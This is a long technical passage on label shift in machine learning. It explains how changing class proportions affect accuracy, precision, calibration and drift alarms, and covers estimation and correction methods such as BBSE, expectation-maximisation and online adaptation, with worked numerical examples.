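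The more common problem is that the bound allows large changes in accuracy when the recalls are far apart, as they often are after training on unequal classes. *Importance Tempering* (Lu, Izzo and colleagues, 2022) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, after reducing five of the classes to a hundredth of the size of the other five. On a test set with equal proportions, the average recall was 67.5%, but the worst class had only 21.5%. The other nine therefore averaged about 73%, so the gap between the best and worst class was at least 51 points. The total variation distance between the training mix and the balanced test set is 0.49, so the bound allows accuracy to change by 25 points or more.

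The direction of the change is also predictable. Classifiers tend to have low recall on classes that were rare in training, so accuracy is likely to fall when those classes become common. The animal classifiers did better partly because they had been pretrained on a large collection of real photographs and their classes were only mildly imbalanced. The largest class had seven times as many examples as the smallest, rather than a hundred times as many. Better training can also narrow the gap. Lu and colleagues raised the worst class's recall to 57.2% by making the network separate rare classes from the rest by a wider margin.

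Even moderate changes in class proportions can cause trouble in automated monitoring. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, note that common drift detectors track the overall error rate, which changes with the class proportions whenever the classifier's error rate differs between classes. Such a detector can raise an alarm even when the classifier is as accurate on each class as before.

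### What the ideal response to new proportions gains

The bound compares a fixed classifier's performance with its past performance. It doesn't measure how much better a classifier could do if adjusted to the new class proportions. The difference is easy to calculate with two overlapping bell curves.

Suppose a classifier receives a single measurement, x. Within each class, x is normally distributed with a variance of 1, and its mean is +1 in class A and −1 in class B. When the classes are equally common, the best rule is to predict A whenever x is above 0. This rule is right for 84.1% of the examples in each class.

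Now let A shrink to 10% of the data and B grow to 90%. The best rule is still to predict whichever class is more probable given x. For these two curves, the log-odds of A are

2x + log [q(A) / q(B)]

With proportions of 10% and 90% the last term is −log 9, and the log-odds are zero at x = (log 9)/2, or about 1.10. The new rule therefore predicts A only when x is above 1.10. For 1,000 examples, the results are:

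| Rule | Correct in A (of 100) | Correct in B (of 900) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old threshold, 0 | 84 | 757 | 84.1% |
| New threshold, 1.10 | 46 | 884 | 93.0% |
| Always predict B | 0 | 900 | 90.0% |

Moving the threshold gains 127 correct answers in B and loses 38 in A, so accuracy rises by almost 9 points.

If the means are +3 and −3 instead, the curves barely overlap. Accuracy is 99.87% at the old threshold and 99.92% at the new optimum, which is about 0.37. The gain is only about 0.06 percentage points because so few examples fall between the two thresholds. No adjustment can gain more than the classifier's error rate, so a classifier that is nearly always right has little to gain. This helps explain the result with the animal pictures. The classifiers trained on the 70/20/10 mix misclassified 2.6% of the test images, so correcting for the proportions could not have gained more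 than 2.6 percentage points.

A small gain in percentage points can still remove a large share of the errors. With the means at +3 and −3, the adjustment cuts errors from 135 to about 77 per 100,000 examples. That would matter to a company that processes millions of payments a day.

The case with means at +1 and −1 raises a more serious objection, which is that stable accuracy doesn't show that a classifier is still adequate. The old classifier's accuracy stayed at 84.1% after the shift because its recall is the same in both classes. But always guessing B would have scored 50% before the shift and scores 90% after it, so the classifier went from 34 points better than guessing to 6 points worse.

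Drummond and Holte define a classifier's operating range as the set of class proportions at which it beats both always predicting A and always predicting B. For the old threshold, the range runs from 15.9% to 84.1% of examples in class A, so a share of 10% is outside it. With the means at +3 and −3, the range runs from 0.14% to 99.86%, so 10% is well inside it. Researchers can easily overlook these limits. When Drummond and Holte approximately reproduced a published comparison of methods on sonar data, two of its four settings were outside the operating range of every classifier they had trained. Those settings varied the relative cost of the two kinds of error instead of the class proportions, but the effect on the calculation is the same.

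For this reason, Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that comparing accuracy directly between samples with different prevalence is generally not meaningful. As an alternative, they describe adjusting the classifier's probabilities to the new prevalence before measuring its accuracy. In the example with means at +1 and −1, this would give 93.0%, the accuracy the classifier could reach using what it has already learned about each class. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) likewise treats adaptation as necessary for a classifier to stay close to optimal under label shift.

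A model's score can improve even as the model goes out of date. In *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* (2023), the frequency of one outcome fell from 1.2% to 0.8% in 2020, and the 2019 model had a higher AUC in 2020 than in 2019. Comparing the model's scores in the two years showed no problem, but comparing it with a newly trained model revealed a shift, which the study attributes to label shift. However, AUC measures only ranking, which strict label shift doesn't affect, so the rise in AUC came from chance or some other change.

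Someone defending the original argument could reply that accuracy is a poor measure of the old classifier's value. If A is a serious disease, a hospital might well prefer the old threshold, which finds 84 of 100 patients with it, while the new one finds 46 and always predicting B finds none. This is a fair defence of the classifier, but anyone who makes it has to give up the claim that label shift is harmless because accuracy stays stable.

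### What the repair requires

The threshold of 1.10 came entirely from the ratio of the new class proportions. The two curves had not changed, so nobody had to measure either class again. With ten classes, a developer needs only nine new proportions, since all ten add up to 1. But after a change in p(x|y), the developer may need fresh examples. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) defines concept shift as a change in both p(x|y) and p(y|x), and treats it as the hardest kind for any model that learns from examples, since no model can be robust to arbitrary changes in how inputs relate to labels.

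The estimate of the new proportions doesn't have to be very precise either. If A makes up 10% of the data and the developer estimates 20%, the threshold moves to 0.69 instead of 1.10, and accuracy is 92.1% instead of 93.0%. Most of the gain remains even though the estimate is twice the true share. A hundred recent labelled examples drawn at random would usually give a better estimate, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

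But the repair can also reduce accuracy. According to *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (2017), the adapted threshold maximises accuracy if the estimated proportions are right and the change is pure label shift. If A still makes up half the data and a developer wrongly moves the threshold to 1.10, accuracy falls from 84.1% to 72.1%, a larger change than the gain from the correct repair.

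The usual methods for estimating the new class proportions from unlabelled data rely on further assumptions. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) assumes that every class appeared in the original data, and its bound on the estimation error grows with the classifier's miscalibration. The correction also depends on calibration, because if the classifier's original probabilities are wrong, the corrected ones generally will be too.

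A harder problem arises when the class that grows was rare in the training data. Knowing the new proportions doesn't make up for what the classifier never learned about that class. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, better training on the same pictures raised the worst class's recall from 21.5% to 57.2%, so much of the weakness was not due to missing information. But 57.2% is still poor, and further improvement may well require more pictures of that class. Even though p(x|y) hasn't changed, the developer needs new examples because the old ones were too few.

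### What the argument establishes

The argument supports only the conclusion that a change in class proportions has little effect on a classifier's accuracy when label shift is strict and the classifier's recall is similar across classes. Whether the classifier is still a good choice depends on how much the classes overlap and on whether anyone adjusts it.

The argument also doesn't show that every label shift does less harm than every change in p(x|y). The lower bound on accuracy describes the worst case for each kind of change, and a mild change in p(x|y) may do less harm than a large change in the label proportions. Khorasani and colleagues found this in their own experiment, where light noise in the training images reduced performance by 0.08 of a point and the 70/20/10 mix reduced it by 0.28, although both differences are close to the variation between training runs.

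## Which performance measures move when class proportions change

With a fixed two-class classifier, every measure based on yes-or-no decisions depends on three numbers: recall on the positive class, specificity and prevalence. Label shift changes only the prevalence. Suppose recall and specificity are both 0.9 and the prevalence falls from 50% to 10%. For 1,000 examples, the results are:

| | 50% positive | 10% positive |
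|---|---|---|
| True positives / false negatives | 450 / 50 | 90 / 10 |
| False positives / true negatives | 50 / 450 | 90 / 810 |
| Recall | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Specificity | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Accuracy | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Precision | 0.900 | 0.500 |
| F1 for the positive class | 0.900 | 0.643 |
| F1 for the negative class | 0.900 | 0.942 |
| F1 averaged over both classes | 0.900 | 0.792 |

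Precision falls because there are now fewer positives to find and more negatives to mislabel. With π for the prevalence, R₁ for recall and R₀ for specificity, the formula is

precision = π R₁ / [π R₁ + (1 − π)(1 − R₀)]

F1 combines precision with recall, so it falls too. The average of F1 over the classes still drops by 11 points here, even though it gives each class equal weight whatever its proportion.

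Accuracy stays at 0.9 only because recall and specificity are equal. Baygin and colleagues considered a recall of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. As prevalence fell from 50% to 0.1%, accuracy rose from 0.850 to 0.900, F1 fell from 0.842 to 0.016, and balanced accuracy stayed at 0.850. The Matthews correlation coefficient fell from 0.704 to 0.074, although some researchers prefer it for unequal classes because it uses all four confusion-matrix counts.

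### Why recall and specificity stay fixed

Prati and de Faria prove algebraically that label shift leaves recall and specificity unchanged. The expected shares of true positives and false negatives in the data both scale with π, the proportion of positives. Recall is the first share divided by the sum of the two, so π cancels. In specificity, 1 − π cancels in the same way.

The proof also applies to a classifier that its developers keep retraining, but only if they calculate its recall at a single point in time. Recall pooled over several months depends on how common positives were in each month. Suppose recall is 0.9 in a month with 500 positives and 0.6 in a month with 100. The classifier identified 510 of the 600 positives, so pooled recall is 0.85, while the plain average of the two months is 0.75.

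Real records show a similar contrast. Prati and de Faria trained a decision tree on 20,000 half-hourly records from an electricity market, froze it and tracked its performance on the next 25,312. F1 and accuracy had correlations of 0.55 and 0.45 with the prevalence of the positive class, far larger than chance would explain. The correlations for recall and specificity were 0.11 and 0.12, within the range expected by chance. This isn't a clean test of label shift, because p(x|y) also changes in these records.

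Measures that don't depend on class proportions, such as recall, still become noisier as a class gets rarer. With 500 positives, the standard error of a recall of 0.9 is 1.3 percentage points, but with 10 positives it is 9.5. If a time slice has no positives, recall is undefined because it is zero divided by zero. In a stream of card transactions with a fraud rate of 0.17%, Prati and de Faria found that 38% of windows of 1,000 transactions contained no fraud. The figure would have been 18% if frauds had arrived independently, but they came in bursts. Some software records an undefined recall as 0, which can look like a sudden failure on a monitoring chart.

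Measures that change with class proportions can also distort comparisons between classifiers tested on the same data. *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026) tested classifiers on diabetes data in which the positive class was more common than in the training population. At a threshold of 0.5, the proposed method appeared to improve F1 by 0.089, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The gain vanished when the baseline's threshold was also chosen on the training population, and AUC did not improve even before that change. The apparent advantage came from a difference in how many examples the classifiers marked as positive.

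### Rankings and probabilities

AUC compares one randomly chosen positive with one randomly chosen negative, so it doesn't depend on how many there are of each. Baygin and colleagues demonstrated this by copying every negative example in a balanced dataset until positives made up 1% of the data. AUC stayed at 0.866, while average precision, which summarises precision across all thresholds, fell from 0.884 to 0.354. The ranking was still useful, since a random ranking would have an average precision of about 0.01 at that prevalence.

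*Balanced Accuracy*, a 2025 paper, applies the same distinction to language models that grade other models' outputs. It recommends checking these graders with balanced accuracy, because a grader's score shouldn't depend on the class mix of the labelled examples developers use to check it.

But AUC doesn't measure whether a classifier's probabilities are still right. Suppose the classifier in the table assigns a probability of 0.9 to every example it labels positive and 0.1 to every example it labels negative. At 50% prevalence, it is perfectly calibrated. At 10% prevalence, only half of the examples assigned 0.9 are positive, and only 1.2% of those assigned 0.1 are. The average gap between the assigned probability and the observed frequency grows from zero to 14 percentage points, although the classifier ranks the examples as before.

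The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0), can stay the same when calibration breaks in this way. Like accuracy, it is an average of one figure for each class, weighted by the class proportions. In this example both figures are 0.09, so the overall score remains 0.09 whatever the proportions. Correcting the forecasts to 0.5 and 0.012 would improve it to 0.055. In general, though, the Brier score and log loss (which penalises confident mistakes more heavily) both change with the class proportions. *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* recommends such scores because they don't depend on a threshold. That is a sensible reason to use them to compare models on the same data, but it doesn't make scores from different years comparable.

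*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) studied 30 medical image classification tasks and found that calibration error grew as the prevalence moved further from its original value. Temperature scaling, a common fix for overconfident models, was not enough to correct it. Temperature scaling divides all log-odds by the same number, whereas label shift adds a constant to them. No single divisor can change the log-odds of +2.2 and −2.2 in the example above to the correct values of 0 and −4.4.

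Flores and colleagues point out that a decision at one threshold only requires the probabilities to fall on the correct side of that threshold, so the model need not be calibrated across the whole range. If the future prevalence is uncertain, the model needs to be well calibrated over a band of scores, because the right cut-off on the original scale depends on the prevalence.

### What changes with more than two classes

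With three or more classes, the recall of each class still stays fixed under label shift. Specificity may not, because researchers usually calculate it for one class against all the others combined. Prati and de Faria give an example with classes A, B and C. The classifier labels three quarters of each class correctly. It mistakes the remaining quarter of A for B, of B for C, and of C for A. The class proportions change from 50/25/25 to 50/12.5/37.5, so A is as common as before. For 800 examples, the results for A are:

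| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of A / B / C | 400 / 200 / 200 | 400 / 100 / 300 |
| A correctly labelled as A | 300 | 300 |
| C wrongly labelled as A | 50 | 75 |
| Recall of A | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| Specificity for A | 0.875 | 0.813 |
| Precision for A | 0.857 | 0.800 |
| F1 for A | 0.800 | 0.774 |

Specificity falls because C, the only class that the classifier mistakes for A, now makes up more of the "not A" group. This change in proportions is label shift for the three-class task but class-conditional shift for the two-class task of separating A from everything else, as with the single label for influenza and colds. An AUC for A against the rest can change for the same reason.

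Specificity for A would have stayed fixed if the classifier had mistaken B and C for A at the same rate, or if the ratio of B to C had not changed. The rate at which the classifier assigns each label to examples of each true class always stays fixed, and so does balanced accuracy, which is the average of the recalls.

The effect can be sizeable in real data. Prati and de Faria trained a classifier to sort computer network traffic into normal traffic and four kinds of attack. When the two rarest became five times as common, specificity for normal traffic fell from 0.955 to 0.880, even though the classifier and what each kind of traffic looked like stayed the same.

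*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves that recall, specificity and AUC stay fixed within each group of people if label shift holds within that group. The overall figures can still change if a group's share of a class changes, just as recall for legitimate phone accounts can change when more of the customers are teenagers.

### Splitting a change in accuracy

When both the class proportions and the recalls change, labelled data from the two periods let researchers estimate how much each contributed to a change in accuracy. Suppose the proportions go from 50/50 to 80/20, and the recalls fall from 0.9 and 0.8 to 0.8 and 0.7. Accuracy falls by 7 points, from 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.85 to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.78.

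The split multiplies the change in each factor by the average of the other factor before and after:

change in accuracy = Σ (average proportion × change in recall) + Σ (average recall × change in proportion)

The sums run over the classes. In the example they are:

- Recalls: 0.65 × (−0.1) + 0.35 × (−0.1) = −0.10
- Proportions: 0.85 × 0.3 + 0.75 × (−0.3) = +0.03

The classifier's lower recalls therefore reduced accuracy by 10 points, while the new class proportions raised it by 3 because the class with the higher recall became more common. Under strict label shift, the change in accuracy due to recalls would be zero, apart from sampling noise.

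In this case the order in which one changes the proportions and the recalls doesn't matter, because both recalls fell by the same amount. But suppose only the first recall falls, from 0.9 to 0.7, while the second stays at 0.8. Accuracy then falls by 13 points. If the proportions change first, the new mix raises accuracy by 3 points and the lower recall then lowers it by 16. If the recall changes first, it lowers accuracy by 10 points and the new mix lowers it by another 3. So the order determines even whether the new proportions raise or lower accuracy. The formula with averages takes the midpoint of the two orders, which attributes all 13 points to recall.

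For precision and F1 the split is also approximate, because these measures don't change linearly with prevalence. Prati and de Faria's simplest method calculates the measure's sensitivity to each factor halfway between the two periods, then multiplies it by the change in that factor. In the opening example, where prevalence alone lowered precision by 0.40, this method gives a fall of 0.31. Dividing the fall in prevalence into four equal steps and adding up the results gives 0.39. For F1, Prati and de Faria found that the simplest method's error was 4% of the true change when prevalence fell from 50% to 30%, and 27% when it fell from 50% to 10%.

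The split can also attribute a change in performance to the classifier when only the class proportions have changed. In the example with A, B and C, F1 for A falls from 0.800 to 0.774. The prevalence of A doesn't change, so a calculation based on recall and specificity for A attributes the whole fall to the classifier's rates. Using the separate error rates for B and C avoids this. Even a correct split doesn't explain why a rate changed. The inputs may look different, the mix of subgroups within a class may have changed, or someone may have retrained the classifier.

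### Which drift detectors raise false alarms

A drift detector monitors a classifier's results as labelled examples arrive and raises an alarm when performance seems to have changed. Prati and de Faria tested whether these detectors raise alarms when only the class proportions change.

They first simulated two-class streams of 1,000 to 3,000 examples, with a prevalence of 50%, 20% or 5%. Halfway through some streams, the prevalence fell to a half or a fifth of its starting value while recall and specificity stayed fixed. In others, recall or specificity fell. The researchers compared these approaches:

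- The Drift Detection Method (DDM), a standard detector, follows the overall error rate. One version follows the errors on each class separately.
- The decomposition alarm follows the part of a change that the split attributes to the classifier's rates.
- Two other detectors follow recall and specificity directly and give older examples less weight. In the time-based version, the weights shrink with every new example. In the class-based version, the weights for a class shrink only when another example of that class arrives.

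Prati and de Faria set the alarm thresholds for all detectors except the two versions of DDM so that about 5% of streams with no change would produce an alarm. They then tested the detectors on 200 new random streams for each setting. The extra false alarms in the table are the share of streams with an alarm under label shift minus the share with an alarm under no change.

| Detector | Alarms with no change | Extra false alarms under label shift | Detects a 0.2 fall in specificity | Detects a 0.2 fall in recall |
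|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDM, overall errors | 6.5% | +4.5 points | 93% | 41% |
| DDM, separate classes | 20.8% | −3.3 points | 96% | 79% |
| Decomposition alarm | 5.2% | +5.5 points | 44% | 53% |
| Recall and specificity, time-based | 5.2% | +6.4 points | 74% | 53% |
| Recall and specificity, class-based | 5.4% | −0.2 points | 86% | 53% |

Some failures were much larger than the averages. For DDM on overall errors, label shift caused no extra false alarms when recall and specificity were equal, but it raised the false alarm rate by up to 70 points when recall was 0.90 and specificity was 0.70. The formula for accuracy predicts this difference. The time-based detector did worst when positives were rare, probably because its recent memory contained too few of them to estimate recall reliably. The version of DDM with separate classes had no extra false alarms under label shift, but it raised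 an alarm in about a fifth of streams in which nothing changed.

The class-based detector raised the fewest false alarms, but it missed almost half of the drops in recall. It missed the most when positives were rare. In streams of 1,000 examples, it detected 19% of the drops when about 25 positives arrived after the change, and 85% when about 250 did.

Prati and de Faria repeated the test with real examples from four datasets on electricity prices, airline delays, network traffic and forest cover. They trained a classifier once on each dataset, then built streams by choosing a class according to the proportions they wanted and drawing a random example from it, which keeps p(x|y) fixed. On the first three datasets, label shift raised false alarms by an average of 7.2 points for the time-based detector and 5.4 points for the decomposition alarm, but lowered them by 1.0 point for the class-based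 detector. On the forest data, false alarms rose by 11.5 points for the time-based detector and again fell slightly for the class-based one.

With several classes, label shift caused false alarms in detectors that relied on one-against-the-rest specificity. In simulations where all of a class's errors went to a single other class, their false alarm rate rose by up to 74 points, while detectors that tracked the error rates for each true class stayed within 3 points of their usual rate. Those simulated error patterns were extreme, but the same problem appeared in the five-class network traffic data. When the two rarest kinds of attack became five times as common, the false alarm rate rose by 60 points for one-against-the-rest detectors with a long memory and did not rise for detectors that tracked each true class's error rates.

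In these experiments, researchers imposed the label shift and every label was available. Real streams are harder to interpret. When Prati and de Faria kept the electricity and airline examples in their original order within each class, between 68% and 99% of streams produced an alarm even without an imposed change. Some of these alarms occurred because successive records resemble one another, but p(x|y) also changes over time. Stricter thresholds removed the alarms, but the detectors then missed almost all of the damage the researchers had deliberately introduced.

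## Estimating new class proportions and correcting a classifier for them

To correct a classifier for label shift, a developer needs the new class proportions. The most direct way to get them is to label a random sample of recent data. When labels are slow or expensive to get, the developer can often estimate the proportions from the classifier's predictions on unlabelled data, because label shift leaves the classifier's error rates within each class unchanged.

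### Two classes

In the previous section, a classifier with recall and specificity of 0.9 made 90 correct and 90 wrong positive predictions on 1,000 examples, of which 10% were positive. Estimating the prevalence by counting those 180 positive predictions would give 18%.

The developer can run this calculation backwards. With π for the unknown prevalence,

0.18 = 0.9π + 0.1(1 − π)

which gives π = 0.08 / 0.8 = 0.10. The general formula is

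prevalence = (share of positive predictions + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

With two classes, inverting a confusion matrix of rates instead of counts gives what epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper.

The formula divides the sampling error in the predictions by recall + specificity − 1. With 1,000 unlabelled examples, a true prevalence of 10%, and a recall and specificity of 0.9, the standard error of the estimated prevalence is 1.5 percentage points. If both rates were 0.6, it would be 7.8 points, which would make the estimate almost useless. If both were 0.5, half of the predictions would be positive at any prevalence, and the formula would require dividing by zero. These figures assume that the developer knows the recall and specificity exactly. In practice, the developer estimates them from a limited number of labelled examples, which adds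 further error.

The formula can also give impossible answers. If only 8% of predictions are positive, the estimated prevalence is −2.5%. This can happen by chance in a small sample, but in a large one it means the error rates have changed. Other failures are harder to notice. If positives start to look different and recall falls to 0.7, the classifier makes 16% positive predictions, and the formula gives a plausible but wrong prevalence of 7.5%.

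### Language models as judges

Researchers now apply the same correction to language models that grade or classify text. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the Rogan–Gladen formula for this setting and estimates the model's recall and specificity from human-labelled examples.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to decide whether pairs of comments by different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On labelled pairs, the judge recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. If it called 10% of a larger collection similar, correcting for these errors would give 8.1%. If it called 3.2% similar, the corrected figure would be zero, because false positives alone could account for that many. The researchers applied the correction to 65,704 pairs. Their labelled set included no pairs of two human reviewers,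 so they had to assume that the judge's error rates were the same for those pairs, which they describe as plausible but untested.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that using one labelled set to correct an LLM judge's scores for several models requires the judge's error rates to be the same for every model. Label shift makes much the same assumption. A newer model might well make subtler mistakes, which the judge would miss more often.

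Correcting the estimated prevalence of a rare event requires a very precise estimate of the false positive rate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) considers a platform where 0.1% of content breaks the rules. A language model with a recall of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.1% would find 900 of the 1,000 violations in a million posts and wrongly flag 999 other posts. The uncorrected prevalence would be almost twice the true one. The correction removes this error if the platform knows both rates. But if it estimated the false positive rate at 0.05% instead of 0.1%, the corrected prevalence would still be about 55% too high.

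Low recall also makes it hard to estimate the true rate from the share of cases flagged. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge with a recall of about 0.2 that looked for defects in conversations with transaction agents. If such a judge flags 10% of turns with no false positives, the true rate is 50%. The paper's estimates range from 29% to 56% under different assumptions about recall and specificity. These figures are only illustrative, because the paper measured recall on patterns of defects, while the formula needs recall on individual turns. The judge flagged nothing in one set of conversations, and the paper concludes that such a result can't put a limit on the true rate without human labels.

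### Several classes

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, extended the correction to any number of classes under the name Black Box Shift Estimation (BBSE). "Black box" means that the method uses only the classifier's outputs, so it works with a neural network, a decision tree or anything else. It has four steps:

1. On labelled data held out of training, measure how often the classifier assigns each label to examples of each true class.
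2. Run the classifier on the new, unlabelled data and record the share of examples that get each label.
3. Solve a system of linear equations for the new class proportions.
4. Divide each new proportion by the old one, and retrain the classifier with these ratios as weights on the old examples.

The equations in step 3 are

q(prediction i) = Σ p(prediction i | class j) q(class j)

with one equation for each label i and a sum over all classes j. Label shift is what allows the developer to use error rates from the old data here.

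As an example, take the classifier from the previous section that labels three quarters of each class correctly and mistakes the rest of A for B, of B for C, and of C for A. Suppose that it labels 46.9% of the new examples as A, 21.9% as B and 31.3% as C. With a, b and c for the unknown proportions, the equations are

0.469 = 0.75a + 0.25c

0.219 = 0.25a + 0.75b

0.313 = 0.25b + 0.75c

Their solution is 50% A, 12.5% B and 37.5% C, up to rounding. Simply counting the predictions would have overstated B's share by 9 percentage points.

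The equations have a single solution only if the confusion matrix is invertible, which means that no class's pattern of predictions is a combination of the other classes' patterns. If a classifier labels influenza and colds the same way, any division of patients between the two illnesses produces the same predictions. However, the classifier doesn't have to be accurate. A two-class classifier with a recall and a specificity of 0.1 is wrong 90% of the time, but the formula works as well as it does at 0.9 because the errors are just as informative.

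A nearly singular matrix, one that is almost not invertible, gives a solution but magnifies errors. Suppose a classifier labels 51% of influenza cases and 49% of colds as influenza. If every patient had a cold instead of influenza, the share of influenza predictions would fall by only 2 points, from 51% to 49%. A 1-point sampling error in that share therefore causes a 50-point error in the estimated proportion of influenza cases.

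Lipton and colleagues express this with the matrix's smallest singular value, σ, which measures how little the predictions can change for a given change in the classes. Their bound on the squared error of the estimated ratios has the form

(constant / σ²) × (‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m)

Here n is the number of labelled examples, m the number of unlabelled ones, k the number of classes and ‖w‖ the length of the vector of true ratios. Halving σ raises the bound as much as cutting the data to about a quarter. In their version of the matrix, σ also depends on how common each class was in the old data, so even a perfect classifier has a small σ if one class was rare. They therefore advise developers who can choose their training examples to collect equal numbers from each class.

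When the matrix isn't invertible, Lipton and colleagues suggest using the classifier's probabilities instead of its decisions, or merging the classes it confuses. If σ is below a chosen threshold, their algorithm makes no correction. It also replaces negative ratios with zero, since a negative weight would train the classifier to make mistakes on that class.

Lipton and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 and on images of handwritten digits (MNIST), changing the class proportions by resampling each class. On the digits, its estimates improved faster with more data than those of an older method that compares the inputs directly. The older method also couldn't handle more than about 8,000 examples, because it has to invert a matrix with a row and a column for every example. But resampling each class keeps p(x|y) fixed, so these tests don't show how well the method works when p(x|y) changes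 slightly.

### Using probabilities instead of decisions

A confusion matrix built from decisions treats a patient with a 51% probability of influenza like one with a 99% probability. The expectation-maximisation (EM) method of Saerens and colleagues uses the probabilities themselves. It alternates between adjusting the probabilities for a guess at the new proportions and using the adjusted probabilities to improve the guess:

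1. Start with the old class proportions as the guess.
2. Adjust the classifier's probabilities for every new example, using the ratio of the guessed proportions to the old ones.
3. Average the adjusted probabilities over all new examples. The averages are the next guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

Suppose a classifier was trained on two equally common classes and gives every example a probability of either 0.9 or 0.1 of being positive. Among 1,000 new examples, 180 get 0.9 and 820 get 0.1. The unadjusted probabilities average 24.4%, which becomes the next guess at the proportion of positives. Adjusting for this guess lowers the probabilities to 0.74 and 0.03, and the average across all the examples falls to 16.2%. The following guesses are 13.2%, 11.7% and 11.0%, approaching 10%. At 10%, the adjusted probabilities are 0.5 and 0.012, and their average is again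 10%, so the guess no longer changes.

EM finds the maximum-likelihood estimate, meaning the class proportions under which the new inputs would be most probable. In symbols, it maximises

Σ log { Σ [q(y) / p(y)] p(y|x) }

where the outer sum runs over the new examples and the inner one over the classes. The result matches the confusion-matrix estimate here because the classifier outputs only two different probabilities. With a wider range of probabilities, EM can use differences that the decisions hide.

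EM's drawback is that it assumes the classifier's probabilities are correct. Suppose an overconfident classifier outputs 0.99 and 0.01 for the same examples, although the correct probabilities on the old data are still 0.9 and 0.1. EM then estimates 17.3% instead of 10%, because it treats almost every positive prediction as correct. Inverting the confusion matrix still gives 10%, because it uses measured error rates.

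Developers can reduce the problem by recalibrating the classifier on held-out data from the old population before running EM. *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (Lecestre, 2026) cites theory and experiments in which maximum likelihood outperforms BBSE, but only when the classifier is well calibrated.

Lecestre also shows which kind of calibration is enough. Among all examples that receive the same set of probabilities, such as 60% influenza, 30% cold and 10% healthy, the classes must occur at those rates. Checking each class separately can miss errors in how the probabilities occur together. The probabilities for the different classes must also vary independently enough to tell the classes apart, because a classifier that always outputs the old class proportions is calibrated but can't distinguish them.

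When both conditions hold, Lecestre proves that the error in the estimated proportions shrinks roughly in proportion to the square root of k/n, apart from a logarithmic factor, where n is the number of new, unlabelled examples. Four times as many examples therefore roughly halve the error. Lecestre also proves that a small share of examples from outside the known classes can add only a limited amount of error. If the classifier's probabilities are correct, the bound on the squared error grows in proportion to that share, whatever those examples look like.

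These results describe how the error scales, but they don't give a useful margin of error. One constant in the proof is 2.1 million, so even with two classes the central bound gives no information until the sample exceeds about 70 million examples. Robustness to a small share of unusual examples also doesn't solve the earlier look-alike virus problem, where 9% of patients had that virus and the methods in this section would estimate the prevalence of the disease at 10% instead of 1%.

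Zhang (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, reports consistently better estimates of class proportions than EM on MNIST and CIFAR-10, at several levels of label shift and with different calibration methods. *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (2025) estimates proportions, with confidence intervals, when the new data contain a class missing from the training data. A statistical model of how the classes are related makes this possible, so the accuracy of the estimates depends on whether that model is right.

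### Proportions that keep changing

BBSE and EM both estimate a single set of class proportions from a batch of data, which is awkward for a clinic where influenza becomes more or less common every week. Using data from a longer period makes the estimate less noisy but more outdated.

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Online Adaptation to Label Distribution Shift*, studied the case where unlabelled examples arrive one at a time and their true labels never become available. Each prediction still gives an estimate of the current class proportions. With a recall and a specificity of 0.9, the two-class formula turns a positive prediction into an estimated prevalence of 112.5% and a negative one into −12.5%. Neither value is possible for a prevalence, but if 18% of predictions are positive, the average of these estimates is 10%.

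Wu and colleagues compared three ways of using these noisy estimates. All of them leave the original classifier alone and update only the weights that multiply its probabilities:

- Follow The History averages all the estimates so far.
- Its fixed-window version averages only the most recent ones, such as the last 1,000.
- Online gradient descent changes the weights slightly after each example, in the direction that should reduce the error rate.

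They tested these on 58,437 computer science papers from arXiv, in order of submission, using a classifier trained on earlier papers to sort them into 23 categories. The results were:

| Method | Error rate |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 27.21% |
| Follow The History | 25.62% |
| Fixed window of 100 papers | 30.14% |
| Fixed window of 1,000 papers | 26.09% |
| Fixed window of 10,000 papers | 25.87% |
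| Online gradient descent | 25.52% |
| Best fixed weights, chosen with the true labels | 25.56% |

Adaptation reduced the error rate by up to 1.7 percentage points. A single correction for the average class proportions over the whole test period could achieve almost all of that gain, so tracking changes within the period added very little. The shortest window did more harm than good because its estimates were too noisy. The terminology of computer science also changed over the years, so the label shift assumption held at best approximately.

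Researchers judge online methods by their regret, the difference between a method's error and that of an ideal competitor. Wu and colleagues use the best fixed weights as the competitor. They prove an upper bound on the average regret of online gradient descent. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of examples, so four times as many examples halve it. The proof assumes that the error rate is a convex function of the weights, or roughly bowl-shaped. They found this approximately true in their experiments but did not prove it.

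Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees*, object to both the assumption and the competitor. They point out that no fixed model can be expected to do well throughout a changing period. In the earlier example with two bell curves, suppose that class A makes up 10% of the data half the time and 90% the other half. The best fixed threshold is right 84.1% of the time, and moving the threshold at each change would raise this to 93.0%. A method could therefore match the best fixed threshold and still be almost 9 points less accurate than it could have been.

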